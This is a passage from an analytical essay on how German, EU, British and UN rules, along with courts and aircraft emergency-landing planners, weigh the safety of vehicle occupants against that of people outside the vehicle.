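A law can bind every carmaker, unlike a survey or a citizens' panel. Germany and the European Union have gone furthest. Their rules forbid a driverless car in an emergency to rank the lives of people outside it below those of its occupants, which in effect caps the occupant weight at 1. British law and the new United Nations rules leave the choice open. None of these texts sets a weight or a cap for the small risks of ordinary driving, where older traffic rules have more effect.

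### Germany's ethics code

The German transport ministry appointed an ethics commission in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 20 rules, published in June 2017, are advisory, but German and European lawmakers later drew on them. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. In rule 8, the commission held that a true choice between one life and another depends on the situation and that nobody can program it in a way that is ethically beyond question.

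Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, although the commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Its last sentence, which deals with occupants and third parties, prohibits people who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who do not.

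Under that principle, a car may not swerve onto the sidewalk and kill a pedestrian to save its passenger from a falling boulder. But the principle doesn't settle what should happen when two cars are about to collide, because the people in both take part in creating the risk. It is also unclear whether a child in the back seat counts as taking part. The commission also held that nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others. In Millar's tunnel, the first principle rules out killing the child in the road and the second rules out requiring the occupant to die, which leaves no permitted option.

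The commission admitted that it had not fully agreed on dilemmas. Jean-François Bonnefon, whom Paulo and colleagues quote, saw nothing wrong with trusting specialists but regretted that citizens had no chance to state their preferences, "especially when the specialists disagreed."

### The statute and the ordinance

Germany changed its road traffic act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), required every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

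1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid damaging one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weight them further by personal characteristics.

The second condition rules out the setting Millar imagined for an animal lover who would hit a wall to spare a deer. The third rules out the Sheffield design's deontological setting, which gives children on board special protection. But being in a car or in a larger group is hardly a personal characteristic, so the statute leaves open how to weigh an occupant against a pedestrian and whether the number of people at risk matters. Paulo and colleagues call the German regulation of dilemmas ambiguous.

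The transport ministry answered the first of those questions in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A driverless car must avoid a collision if it can do so by braking, or by a maneuver that endangers nobody inside or outside the car. If it can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's lives, it must not rank those people's protection below its occupants'. The rule is still in the ordinance, which the Bundestag, the federal parliament, last amended in May 2026.

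A car that protects its occupants whatever the harm to others breaks this rule. Cars with a weight of 1 or 0.5 comply, because the rule forbids favoring the occupants but allows favoring everyone else. A passenger could legally turn the dial of Contissa and colleagues down from the midpoint but not up. If a car with four passengers runs over one pedestrian because it counts every life equally, it has not ranked the pedestrian's life lower, but it still offsets one life against four, which the ethics commission rejected.

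A carmaker could also reach occupant-first results without ranking occupants above anyone else. In the tunnel case, a weight of 1 makes the two certain deaths count equally, so a car that breaks ties by staying in its lane would always kill the child.

The German ordinance requires a car to weigh the risks to everyone and everything it detects and choose its maneuver accordingly. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand access to the software and algorithms. It must also approve any change to an approved car before the company uses it, so a company needs approval to increase the weight its software gives to occupants' safety.

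The most useful rule for ordinary driving is a general traffic rule. Germany's road traffic code requires motorists to leave at least 1.5 meters when they overtake a cyclist in town and 2 meters outside it. Driverless cars must obey traffic law, so this minimum applies to them however their planners weigh occupants against third parties. It works like a cap on risk to third parties, since no saving in time or gain in occupant safety allows the car to pass closer. Above the minimum, the planner can decide how to divide the remaining risk.

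### The European Union's advice and its rules

In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission, chaired by Bonnefon, thought regulators might be unable to prescribe exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash. They could still regard the car's behavior as ethical if it followed from the way the car always distributes risk to promote safety and equality between categories of road users. The group wanted cars to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is needed to give them the same protection as others. It also recommended that no category of road user should face more risk from automated cars than from conventional driving. The recommendations aren't binding and don't specify how much weight to give each group's safety, but a company that followed them could not make passengers safer at the expense of cyclists.

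Two years later, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set binding technical requirements that a fully automated vehicle must meet before an authority approves its type for sale. Two of them closely follow the German rules. Where a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by personal characteristics. The protection of life outside the vehicle also "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of life inside. Under a third, milder provision, the vehicle's strategy should take account of how vulnerable other road users are.

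All three appear under the heading of emergency operation. In normal traffic, the car must keep "appropriate distances" and give the highest priority to human life, but an engineer can't work out from this whether it should move 20 cm away from a cyclist. Approval also depends on the absence of "unreasonable risk," which means that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. Suppose that conventional taxis in a city kill 10 occupants and 10 people outside over a certain distance, while an automated taxi would kill 2 occupants and 15 people outside. The overall risk is lower, because deaths fall from 20 to 17, but the risk to people outside is 50% higher. This taxi would fail the expert group's test. To reject it under the regulation, an authority would have to argue that the rule against subordinating people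 outside the vehicle extends beyond emergencies.

The Commission has since amended the regulation but left these rules unchanged. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) mainly adds requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. It caps the car's speed at 30 km/h and requires it to avoid every collision with people or obstacles that are in its path, cross it or cut in. If a car can always stop in time, nobody has to decide whom it should hit. Lawmakers can therefore remove some trade-offs by limiting speed, though few passengers would accept such a low limit on a country road.

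The European rules also apply to fewer cars than their wording suggests. Except for valet parking, the EU scheme allows no more than 1,500 registrations of each driverless type per year. Member states also still regulate their own traffic, so a car of an approved type may not be allowed to drive on their roads. The European driving schools' association wrote in January 2026 that few member states have rules allowing highly automated vehicles on their roads (EFA, 2026).

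### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the trade-off between occupants and third parties to a later statement of safety principles. The transport secretary must issue the statement after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups, and Parliament can reject it. The statement must aim to make authorized vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025, and the government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

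Neither aim divides risk between occupants and third parties. The first compares the car with a good driver, but careful people differ over whether they would drive into a wall to spare a child, and drivers don't lose their licenses for refusing to. The second concerns total safety, so it has the same gap as the European definition. The statement could still include a rule like the European rule, since neither aim conflicts with it.

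The UN rules follow a similar pattern. On June 24, 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The main requirements are for manufacturers to run audited safety management systems, show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human, and monitor and report how the cars perform after sale (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, Global Issues, 2026). None of these requirements specifies how a planner should compare an occupant with a pedestrian. The rules are now UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, trucks and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). UN News expected them to take effect within about a month, although a regulation under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement normally starts only after governments have had six months to object.

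### The hijacked airliner

A state that went further and ordered cars to sacrifice one person for others might violate its own constitution. Germany's highest court considered a related case in 2006. It concerned an aviation security act that the Bundestag passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and a 2003 incident in which a man circled over Frankfurt in a stolen motor glider. The act allowed the defense minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use to kill people, if nothing else could stop it.

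On February 15, 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power. One reason was that the constitution did not allow the federal government to use military weapons in such an operation, a position the court later partly relaxed. More fundamentally, the court held that shooting down an airliner to save people on the ground would treat its innocent passengers and crew as mere objects. This would violate their right to life and their human dignity, which no parliamentary majority can set aside.

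The government's side argued that people who board an airplane accept the possibility of being shot down, but the court called this an unrealistic fiction. The government's side also argued that the passengers would soon die anyway. The court answered that the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last, and that a minister on the ground could rarely be sure of the facts. It also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon. It accepted that the state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that respect the rights of the people on board. Its objection about dignity did not apply to an aircraft carrying only the attackers or nobody.

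Applied to cars, this reasoning would count heavily against a law that required a car to kill its one passenger whenever that would save five pedestrians, and equally against one that required it to kill a bystander to save five passengers. It also undercuts the argument that occupants should bear the risk because they consented to it, since getting into a robotaxi is no more a consent to be sacrificed than boarding an airliner is. These objections don't apply to an empty car, so a state could require it to wreck itself.

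The analogy fails in two ways. If the air force holds its fire, the state has killed nobody, whereas a car that cannot stop will hit someone on any path. And if the state approves the car without setting a rule, the carmaker's cost function determines who is hit, so declining to decide doesn't clear the state of responsibility as holding fire does.

The second difference is that a minister who gives the order to fire knows that particular people will almost certainly die, whereas a traffic rule is made years before any crash and applies to everyone, most of whom will never be in one. A rule that gives every cyclist another 20 cm of space raises each occupant's risk of death by two in a billion per pass. States already make such choices when they set speed limits or put up guardrails, and the judgment does not forbid them. The ethics commission relied on much the same difference when it rejected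 offsetting victims against one another but allowed programming that reduces injuries in general.

I am less convinced by a third possible difference, that car occupants are part of the danger in a way airline passengers are not, because their own car threatens the pedestrian. A passenger asleep in the back of a taxi has no more control over the taxi than an airline passenger has over a hijacked jet.

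On this reading, a state may set a maximum occupant weight and cap everyday risks, but it may not order a car to drive an innocent person to certain death because doing so would save more lives. Rules that fall between these two, such as one that exposes an occupant to a 30% risk of death, are harder to judge. The court set no threshold for them that a programmer could apply.

### Why the state has the best claim

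Each private party represents only one side. Steve in the tunnel speaks for himself, and a carmaker depends on people who buy cars. Legislators answer to both occupants and third parties, who can vote them out, and they must decide in public. They can also bind all carmakers at once, so no company gains sales by breaking a cooperative standard. Gogoll and Müller saw this advantage in a mandatory setting. If a majority of drivers voted for rules that endanger cyclists, courts could review those rules against basic rights.

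Paulo and colleagues add that the state may be obliged to act. The European Court of Human Rights holds that states must protect people from avoidable dangers. If a car could save either A or B and will otherwise kill both, that duty might require a state to allow a choice between them. Paulo and colleagues reject the comparison with emergencies in which one person must decide in seconds, because a government that regulates cars makes general rules for accidents it knows will happen. Letting both people die so that the law stays "blameless" seems to them a large sacrifice in something as common as road traffic.

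The argument gives the state a better claim than anyone else to set the trade-off, but this does little for pedestrians if the state doesn't act on it. The European Commission's regulation lets the manufacturer define the acceptance criteria against which the authorities will judge its remaining risk. The manufacturer must take account of accident data and of careful human driving where data are available, but it still largely sets the standard it has to meet. A company could pass with a planner that gives occupants four times the weight of cyclists in normal traffic, as long as total deaths fell and the planner weighted both equally in emergencies.

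Engineers need some freedom, because legislators cannot write a rule for every traffic situation. *According to Whose Morals?* notes that the EU's AI Act requires transparency and human oversight but does not prescribe moral rules, and the paper calls for a public framework of principles to fill that gap. Two short additions to the European regulation would fill much of it while letting engineers decide how to comply. One would extend the ban on favoring occupants to normal driving. The other would apply the test of unreasonable risk separately to occupants, to people in other vehicles, and to people on foot or on bicycles.

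### Who votes on the rule

No directly elected chamber has voted on the rule that deals most directly with the conflict between occupants and third parties. In Germany, the Bundestag voted on the priority of human life and on personal characteristics, but the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr issued the sentence about occupants and third parties, with the consent of the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. The Commission issued the European version after a committee of national officials had given its opinion. The lack of such a vote is especially awkward in Germany, where constitutional doctrine requires parliament itself to decide matters essential to basic rights.

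The UN text is even further removed from voters. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June 2026, and the Canadian delegate recalled that the work had begun a decade earlier. Few voters in any of the countries involved could have named the body. In April 2026, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, made a similar complaint about driver assistance in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026). It warned that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" could soon permit hands-off driving in European cities.

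Parliaments normally leave technical rules, such as standards for brake fluid, to specialists. This is useful because specialists from many countries can agree on a test procedure that one legislature would get wrong. But expertise doesn't settle how much weight to give occupants. It would therefore be sensible for parliament to vote on the maximum weight, the cap and the groups that must not lose, and for the technical bodies to work out how to test for them. Voting on those few points would take parliament less time than the rest of the German statute did.

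### Testing on the public

Eriksson (2026) concludes in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the EU approval process never resolves the risks of systems whose behavior nobody can fully inspect in advance. Regulators limit where the cars may drive, test how the whole car behaves in selected scenarios instead of how its parts work, and monitor it after it goes on sale. In Eriksson's view, regulators and companies keep adjusting both the rules and the technology after approval, so the public "have been enrolled as subjects of a continuously extended laboratory."

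Unlike patients in a drug trial, who sign a form and can leave, pedestrians are not asked whether they want to take part in tests of driverless cars, and they can avoid the cars only by staying off the street. To allow testing in Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority may exempt a vehicle from the statute's section on driverless cars and from most of the ordinance. The exemption can cover both rules on endangering human life. The applicant must still explain how its plans take the statute's requirements into account, and a supervisor who can take over must be present. But the protection for people outside the car is optional during testing, when the least is known about how the car behaves.

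Individual consent cannot be the standard, because one objector could then keep new vehicles off public roads, and towns don't ask each resident before allowing learner drivers to use them. Public permission can replace individual consent only if the public knows what it is permitting. For a trial on city streets, that would mean publishing the occupant weight and any cap beforehand, reporting injuries by group, and giving residents a body that can stop the trial. Regulators should also have no power to waive the ban on favoring occupants. Developers need exemptions from rules about steering wheels and mirrors, but it is hard to see what they would learn from valuing a cyclist's life less than an occupant's.

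### What courts decide afterwards

Where the rules are vague or missing, a court will judge the trade-off after someone has been hurt. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care. A well-known American version of this test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

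In the lane example, moving from the middle of the lane to a position 20 cm further from the cyclist saves 10 cyclists over a billion passes and causes 4 other deaths, 2 of them in the automated car. If all lives count equally, the test requires the move, and a company whose cars stayed in the middle was negligent. It could defend itself only by valuing its occupants' lives at more than four times those of other people, and few lawyers would want to argue that to a jury. However, courts seldom make this calculation openly, and a jury that has met the cyclist's parents may give little thought to occupants who were never hurt.

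Product liability depends on whether the car was defective, not on how the company behaved. A new EU directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the second test, a victim could use the European rule on occupants. If a car ranked a pedestrian's life below its passenger's, it broke a mandatory safety requirement, and the court can presume that the car was defective. The court can also order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses.

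The rule also protects the manufacturer, which isn't liable for a defect that results from obeying the law. It therefore has a good defense if a dead passenger's family complains that the car did not put the passenger first. The defense is weaker if the manufacturer chose a weight of 0.5 itself, because no law required it to go below 1.

Many victims will never need to ask whether the car made the right choice. In Germany the keeper of a car, usually its owner, is liable for the injuries it causes even without fault. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the Bundestag kept that system when it first regulated automated driving in 2017. It doubled the limits to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property where an automated function caused the crash, but declined to extend strict liability to manufacturers. In Britain, under a 2018 act, the car's insurer pays first and can then pursue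 whoever was responsible. Both systems get money to the injured sooner. But a court that doesn't have to find fault doesn't have to judge the car's choice, so the payments do little to clarify the standard for that choice.

Criminal courts would have to rule on the choice between lives. English judges have long been reluctant to accept necessity as a defence for killing. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), they convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing a cabin boy to survive. In 2000, however, the Court of Appeal allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins although the weaker twin would die. Paulo and colleagues read this as a partial departure from the old rule. On the prevailing view in German law, killing one innocent person to save another is unlawful but may go unpunished, because people cannot be legally required to sacrifice themselves.

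That excuse suits a driver who swerves to save his own life. The German criminal code grants it only to people who are protecting themselves, a relative or someone close to them, and an engineer who programs a car has usually never met its passenger. Some German lawyers would go further and treat such a choice as justified, but an engineer could not count on a judge agreeing. *Regulating driving automation in the EU* argues that European lawmakers have concentrated on technical standards and neglected criminal liability. Until they address it, an engineer who follows the European rule on occupants can show that the car met the standard for approval, but cannot be certain that a prosecutor will accept this as a defence if someone dies.

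## Applying the trade-off to aircraft

In most aircraft, the person who decides between occupants and third parties is still on board, unlike the engineer who programs a car. When an engine fails, the pilot picks the landing site, shares the danger with the passengers and has wide legal authority over the decision. Automated planners are starting to take over parts of that decision. Their published formulas differ in how much weight they give the people on board, and some leave them out.

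### Minutes to decide and nowhere to stop

A car in trouble can usually brake, which makes almost everyone safer. An airplane without power has to come down, and it can reach fewer places with every second. A light aircraft like a Cessna 172 glides about 1.5 nautical miles for each 1,000 feet of height. From 3,000 feet, its pilot has roughly four minutes and can reach sites up to 4.5 nautical miles away, minus the distance lost to wind and turns. Four minutes is long enough for software to compare dozens of sites and for a person to choose among them.

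Hesitation reduces the options, though. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost nearly all thrust after hitting geese over New York and landed in the Hudson River three and a half minutes later. All 155 occupants survived. Captain Chesley Sullenberger told investigators that trying for a runway and falling short could have been catastrophic for people on the ground as well as everyone on board. In simulator tests for the US National Transportation Safety Board, some pilots who turned back immediately reached a runway, but a run with a 35-second delay, added to allow for the time a real crew needs to understand what has happened, ended in a crash.

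The interests of the people on board and those on the ground often coincide, because a large, flat, empty field is the best landing site for both. They conflict over places such as roads, beaches and sports grounds, which are smooth enough to land on but may have people on them.

People on the ground also have a stronger moral claim than most people near a car. A pedestrian uses the road and can watch the traffic, but someone asleep in a house has taken no part in the flight and cannot get out of the way. They are closer to Kauppinen's sunbather than to a pedestrian. This supports a strict third-party cap, but a large number of people on board can weigh against it. If an airliner with 150 passengers must come down either in the open sea or on a beach with two people on it, counting lives equally might well favor the beach.

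Such conflicts are uncommon. In American general aviation, which covers most flying other than airline and military flights, only a few of the several hundred people killed in a typical year are on the ground.

### The pilot's authority

American regulations make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks. The International Civil Aviation Organization's rules of the air give pilots in other countries similar final authority. The emergency exemption does not extend to criminal law.

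None of these provisions specifies how a pilot should weigh a passenger against a stranger. Regulators protect people on the ground mainly by restricting flights before anything goes wrong. Under the FAA's rule on minimum altitudes, a pilot must fly high enough to make an emergency landing without undue hazard to people or property below if an engine fails. European rules require the same over towns and open-air crowds. Like Germany's minimum distance for overtaking a cyclist, this limit applies regardless of how the pilot would weigh passengers against people on the ground. But it does not apply during takeoff and landing, when an aircraft is low and can reach the fewest places to land in an emergency.

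Pilot training deals mostly with survival on board. The FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* advises pilots to let the wings and landing gear absorb the impact so that the cabin stays intact, and warns that the desire to save the airplane can lead to bad decisions. Student pilots therefore learn to put people ahead of the aircraft. They also learn to avoid built-up areas, but they are not given a ratio for weighing the risk to occupants against the risk to people on the ground when the empty site is more dangerous for those on board.

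It makes sense to leave this judgment to the pilot, who can see the ground, knows how the aircraft is handling and must account for the decision afterwards. The pilot also shares the danger, but this is a more doubtful qualification. It gives the pilot a reason to be careful and a possible defense of necessity, but also a personal interest in choosing the smoother site.

In August 2017, a Cessna 152 carrying an instructor and a student lost power near Lisbon and landed on a crowded beach at Costa da Caparica. It killed a man and an eight-year-old girl on the beach, while both occupants walked away. The alternative was to land in the sea beside the beach. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has told pilots that about 88% of controlled landings on water cause few injuries, and rescuers would have been close by. On those odds, a planner using an occupant weight of 1 would have chosen the water.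 But a pilot with a dead engine and little height has no time for this calculation, and may not see how crowded the beach is until it is too late to turn.

In December 2008, a Marine Corps F/A-18 with engine trouble was approaching San Diego. The pilot could have landed at a naval air station he could reach over water, but with the agreement of officers on the ground he continued to his own base, over houses. The second engine failed on the way. He ejected safely, and the jet killed four members of one family. The Marine Corps concluded that he should have landed at the naval air station, and it relieved four officers of duty. The harmful decision was the choice of route, which the pilot and his superiors made while the aircraft could still fly.

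### Adding up the risks at a landing site

Landing planners try to make such comparisons faster than a pilot can. Di Donato and Atkins (2017), in *Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning*, score each site with a weighted sum:

site risk = Wh·Rh + Wp·Rp + Wv·Rv + Wa·Ra

The four terms are the risk to people on the ground (Rh), to property on the ground (Rp), and to the aircraft (Rv), and a penalty for a small landing area (Ra). In a case study of Milan, each term's weight (W) is 0.25. The three risks take the value 0, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high. The area penalty runs from 0 for the largest fifth of sites to 1 for the smallest fifth.

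The planner takes its sites from OpenStreetMap, a public map database. It looks for open ground such as farmland, lakes and car parks, cuts out a 10-meter margin around hazards such as power lines, and discards areas too small for the aircraft. These are some of the resulting scores before the penalty for area:

| Site | People on the ground | Property | Aircraft | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared building land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
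| Farmland | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Lake or river | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sports ground, business hours | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Car park, business hours | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

With equal weights, a high risk to people on a sports ground counts as much as a high risk of losing the aircraft in a lake. If the sports ground is in the largest fifth of sites and the lake in the smallest, the planner selects the sports ground by 0.25 to 0.50. The small drone in the Milan study carries nobody, so this choice would mean endangering people to save a machine. Di Donato and Atkins use the weights and levels only for illustration, and they note that acceptable risk levels would need careful discussion with the people concerned. Raising Wh to 0.7 and lowering the other weights to 0.1 would give the sports ground a score of 0.7 and the lake 0.1.

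The formula has no separate term for occupants. That is correct for a drone, but Di Donato and Atkins also have light airplanes in mind. A designer who applied the formula to a light airplane would have to use damage to the aircraft as a measure of injuries to the people inside. It is a poor measure, because an airplane that lands on a lake may be a total loss even if everyone on board swims ashore.

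To estimate how many people are below, the planner combines a census with mobile phone records for 10,000 squares, each 235 meters wide:

occupancy = (1 − *r*) × census share + *r* × phone share

Each share is the fraction of the region's people or phone activity in one square. The factor *r* is current phone activity across the region divided by its usual daily peak, capped at 1. At night, when few people use their phones, the estimate relies mostly on where people live. If activity in a square rises above twice its normal level, the planner raises the risk to people there by one step.

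The method can miss a large crowd. When Milan's two big football clubs played each other on December 22, 2013, phone activity around the stadium rose before and after the match but was unremarkable during it, although the stadium was full. A planner that relied on live phone data could have missed the crowd. Loading the dates of planned events before the flight, which Di Donato and Atkins also suggest, would help more.

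The planner adds a penalty for the people it flies over on the way to a landing site. In one test, a drone in trouble over central Milan at 6 a.m. crosses the city center to reach cleared building land with a landing risk of zero. At 9 a.m., when the offices are full, it leaves the center to the south and accepts a slightly riskier farm field. Another weight balances flying over people against landing safely. It is set to 50 because that value made the routes vary sensibly over a weekday. Like the weights in Geisslinger's simulations, it is not based on a moral argument.

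### Counting the people on board

NASA's emergency landing planner does count occupants. Its designers had in mind accidents such as United Airlines Flight 232, which lost its hydraulic controls in 1989 and broke up while landing at Sioux City, Iowa. Meuleau, Plaunt and Smith (2008), in *Emergency Landing Planning for Damaged Aircraft*, measure risk as the expected loss of life and calculate it for the approach to a runway as follows:

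approach risk = (0.1·N + B) × P

Here B is the number of people on board, N is the number of people per square mile along the approach, and P is the probability of losing control. The formula assumes that a crash would kill everyone on board and everyone within a tenth of a square mile. It adds the two groups together, so the occupant weight is 1.

Suppose an airliner with 150 people on board can approach one runway over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, or another over farmland with 20. The bracket is 1,150 for the city and 152 for the farmland. If the chance of losing control over the city is 1%, the planner chooses the farmland unless the chance there is above 7.6%. A planner that counted only the occupants would choose the city whenever the chance over farmland was above 1%. Under equal weighting, passengers can face more than seven times the risk because a crash in the city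 would kill many more people.

The equality applies only during the approach, when the aircraft is low and near the runway. For the journey to the airport and for the landing itself, the formulas multiply the probability of an accident by B alone, which leaves out people under the route. A planner using these formulas might have missed much of the danger in San Diego, depending on where it set the start of the approach.

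Meuleau and colleagues intend the numbers only for ranking options. They assume, for example, a 2% chance per nautical mile that further damage will make the pilot lose control. Taken literally, that rate would mean a crash on 64% of 50-mile diversions. The assumption favors nearby airports, but it also changes how the planner trades a longer flight against a quieter approach.

### Separate maps

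A patent granted to Carnegie Mellon University and the company Near Earth Autonomy keeps the risks apart for longer. Strabala, Scherer and Arcot (2020), in *Contingency landing site map generation system*, start with three maps that score every location from 0 to 1 for the presence of people, damage to property and damage to the aircraft. They combine the maps in two steps, with these example weights:

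- damage = (aircraft + 3 × property) / 4
- overall risk = (damage + 2 × people) / 3

The patent includes a table of scores for different kinds of land. For flat, smooth ground they give the following results:

| Land | Aircraft | Property | People | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest or open water | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Pasture or hay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Cultivated crops | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
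| Low-density housing | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

On these figures, an aircraft should crash into a forest to avoid damaging a hayfield. That could be reasonable for a cheap drone but absurd with a family on board. Strabala and colleagues say the weights should depend on the mission and prioritize protecting the aircraft if it is carrying anyone. Changing the relative weights of aircraft and property would be enough to rank the hayfield above the forest. A field of crops is usually empty, but it could at best tie with the forest unless the designer also reduced the weight on people.

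Another version in the same patent adds a fourth map, for the risk to the lives of people on board. The operator ranks the four risks. In the patent's example, people on the ground come first, followed by people on board, property on the ground and the aircraft. Software assigns each risk a numbered class, with 1 as the lowest risk, and writes the numbers side by side in order of priority. A site with the classes 1, 2, 2 and 3 scores 1223, and the aircraft goes to the site with the lowest score.

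This order is close to the one the Ethan system uses for uncrewed aircraft, but it adds a separate place for occupants. Fixed classes also avoid the circular rankings that pairwise comparisons can produce, but only because differences within a class don't count. In the patent's example, the lowest class for people on the ground covers anything up to one expected death. The road, the field and the river from the three-site example would all fall into that class, so the choice would depend on the risk to occupants. If the classes for occupants were fine enough to tell the sites apart, a rule that officially puts people on the ground first would choose the road, the most dangerous site for them.

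Strabala and colleagues use classes because the underlying estimates are too rough for precise scores. That is a good reason to ignore the difference between 0.60 and 0.61 expected deaths, but not the difference between 0.60 and 0.02.

### People in other aircraft

An aircraft in trouble can also endanger people in the air. Near a large airport, a gliding airplane may cross the paths of airliners carrying hundreds of people, who are third parties too. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) presents a planner that tries to avoid both busy airspace and densely populated ground. Tekaslan and Atkins tested it on simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182 around Washington, D.C., using traffic data from January 29, 2025, the day an airliner and an Army helicopter collided there.

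The planner first uses a score to choose a runway. Half of the score depends on how much spare height the aircraft would have on the way there. Airports without commercial traffic and airports that are not military bases each gain 0.15, a headwind counts for 0.10 and the size of the runway for 0.05. The number of people living near the runway affects only the route, not this score, and the planner ignores it above 5,000 feet.

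Tekaslan and Atkins measure the danger in seconds. Ten seconds over the most crowded ground count as 10, and so do 20 seconds over ground half as crowded. They do the same for air traffic, and combine the two as follows:

joint risk = 0.9075 × air traffic + 0.0925 × population

One second in the busiest airspace therefore counts as much as almost ten seconds over the most crowded neighborhood. The ratio comes from the average densities of traffic and population on the two maps. It does not include the probability of a collision or crash, or the number of people either would kill, so it cannot show which route would result in fewer deaths.

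In one set of 1,000 simulated emergencies, the team compared the planner's routes with those of a simpler method that joins turns and straight lines. The new planner had the lower joint risk in 697 of the 963 cases where both methods found a route, and its average joint risk was 11.9, against 16.8 for the simpler method. It did better at avoiding traffic than at avoiding people. It flew over more densely populated ground than the simpler method in 367 cases, and over less in 559. In the worst of those 367, it spent the equivalent of 148 seconds over the most crowded ground, against 27.6 for the simpler route, and cut the traffic figure only from 5.6 seconds to 0.3, so the simpler route was better by the team's own formula.

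Considering people on the ground also takes time. On a laptop, the planner took an average of 2.9 seconds to find a route to the best runway when it considered only air traffic, and 9 seconds when it added population. The 9-second average rose to nearly 30 seconds if the planner also had to try other runways. Tekaslan and Atkins set a target of three seconds, about as long as it takes to steady a Cessna after an engine failure. Within that limit, the planner had a 36% chance of finding a route with a lower joint risk than the simpler method's. Since the simpler method takes less than a second, an aircraft could start on that method's route and switch if the planner found a better one. Computers could also work out many of the routes before takeoff.

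Both this planner and NASA's consider only airports as landing sites. This restriction favors the people on board before any formula applies, because a runway is usually the safest place for them. An aircraft that can barely reach an airport across a suburb might do less harm by landing in a river, but an ethics module could not choose the river because neither planner includes it as an option.

### Who picks from the list

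With NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, the pilot decides where to land. *The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment* (Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of the planner in a full-motion airliner simulator with five professional crews, for two days each. After a failure in flight, the planner produced a ranked list of runways in under six seconds and marked the main problems with each, such as low cloud or a short runway. The crews could select any of them or plan their own route.

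In bad weather, crews generally decided faster with the planner's list. In a few of the hardest cases, crews with a plain list of nearby airports needed more than 20 minutes to decide, while crews with the planner took four or five. The planner made no measurable difference in good weather, though the pilots liked it. These results are only suggestive because there were so few crews and they grew familiar with the scenarios.

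The crews did not always follow the planner's ranking. Several chose a 13,000-foot runway at Colorado Springs that the planner had ranked low because of blowing snow and a strong crosswind. Almost all of them crashed. Those who chose the top option, a shorter runway with a good headwind, generally landed safely. Leaving the choice to the pilot makes it clear who is responsible, but a good ranking then helps only if the pilot trusts it.

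A single ranking hides the trade-off from the pilot as well. The total includes danger to people under the approach, so a pilot who picks the top option may unknowingly accept more risk on board to spare a town. Showing expected deaths on board and on the ground separately would leave the moral choice to the pilot, who has the legal authority to make it. A pilot busy with a damaged aircraft might have no time to consider both numbers, and would then need a sensible default.

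Meuleau and colleagues warned that certifying the planner would be slow and expensive. Nobody knew how to verify that it would give the best advice in every case, and this gap would also expose manufacturers to more liability. They suggested running the planner on a tablet or in an airline's dispatch center, since neither would need certification. That might get a useful tool to pilots sooner, but it would also let a software company decide how much weight to give occupants' safety relative to third parties' without review by an aviation authority.

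Tekaslan and Atkins describe two ways to use their planner. In one, the aircraft's computer shows the candidate routes to the pilot or to an operator on the ground. In the other, the computer itself selects the route with the lowest risk, even if that risk is only slightly lower. Both use the same formula, but in the second nobody reviews the result before the aircraft acts on it.

### Landing with no pilot

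Garmin Autoland, which is already in service, makes this choice by itself. The FAA first certified the system in 2020 to land a light aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport, radios air traffic control in a synthetic voice, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine.

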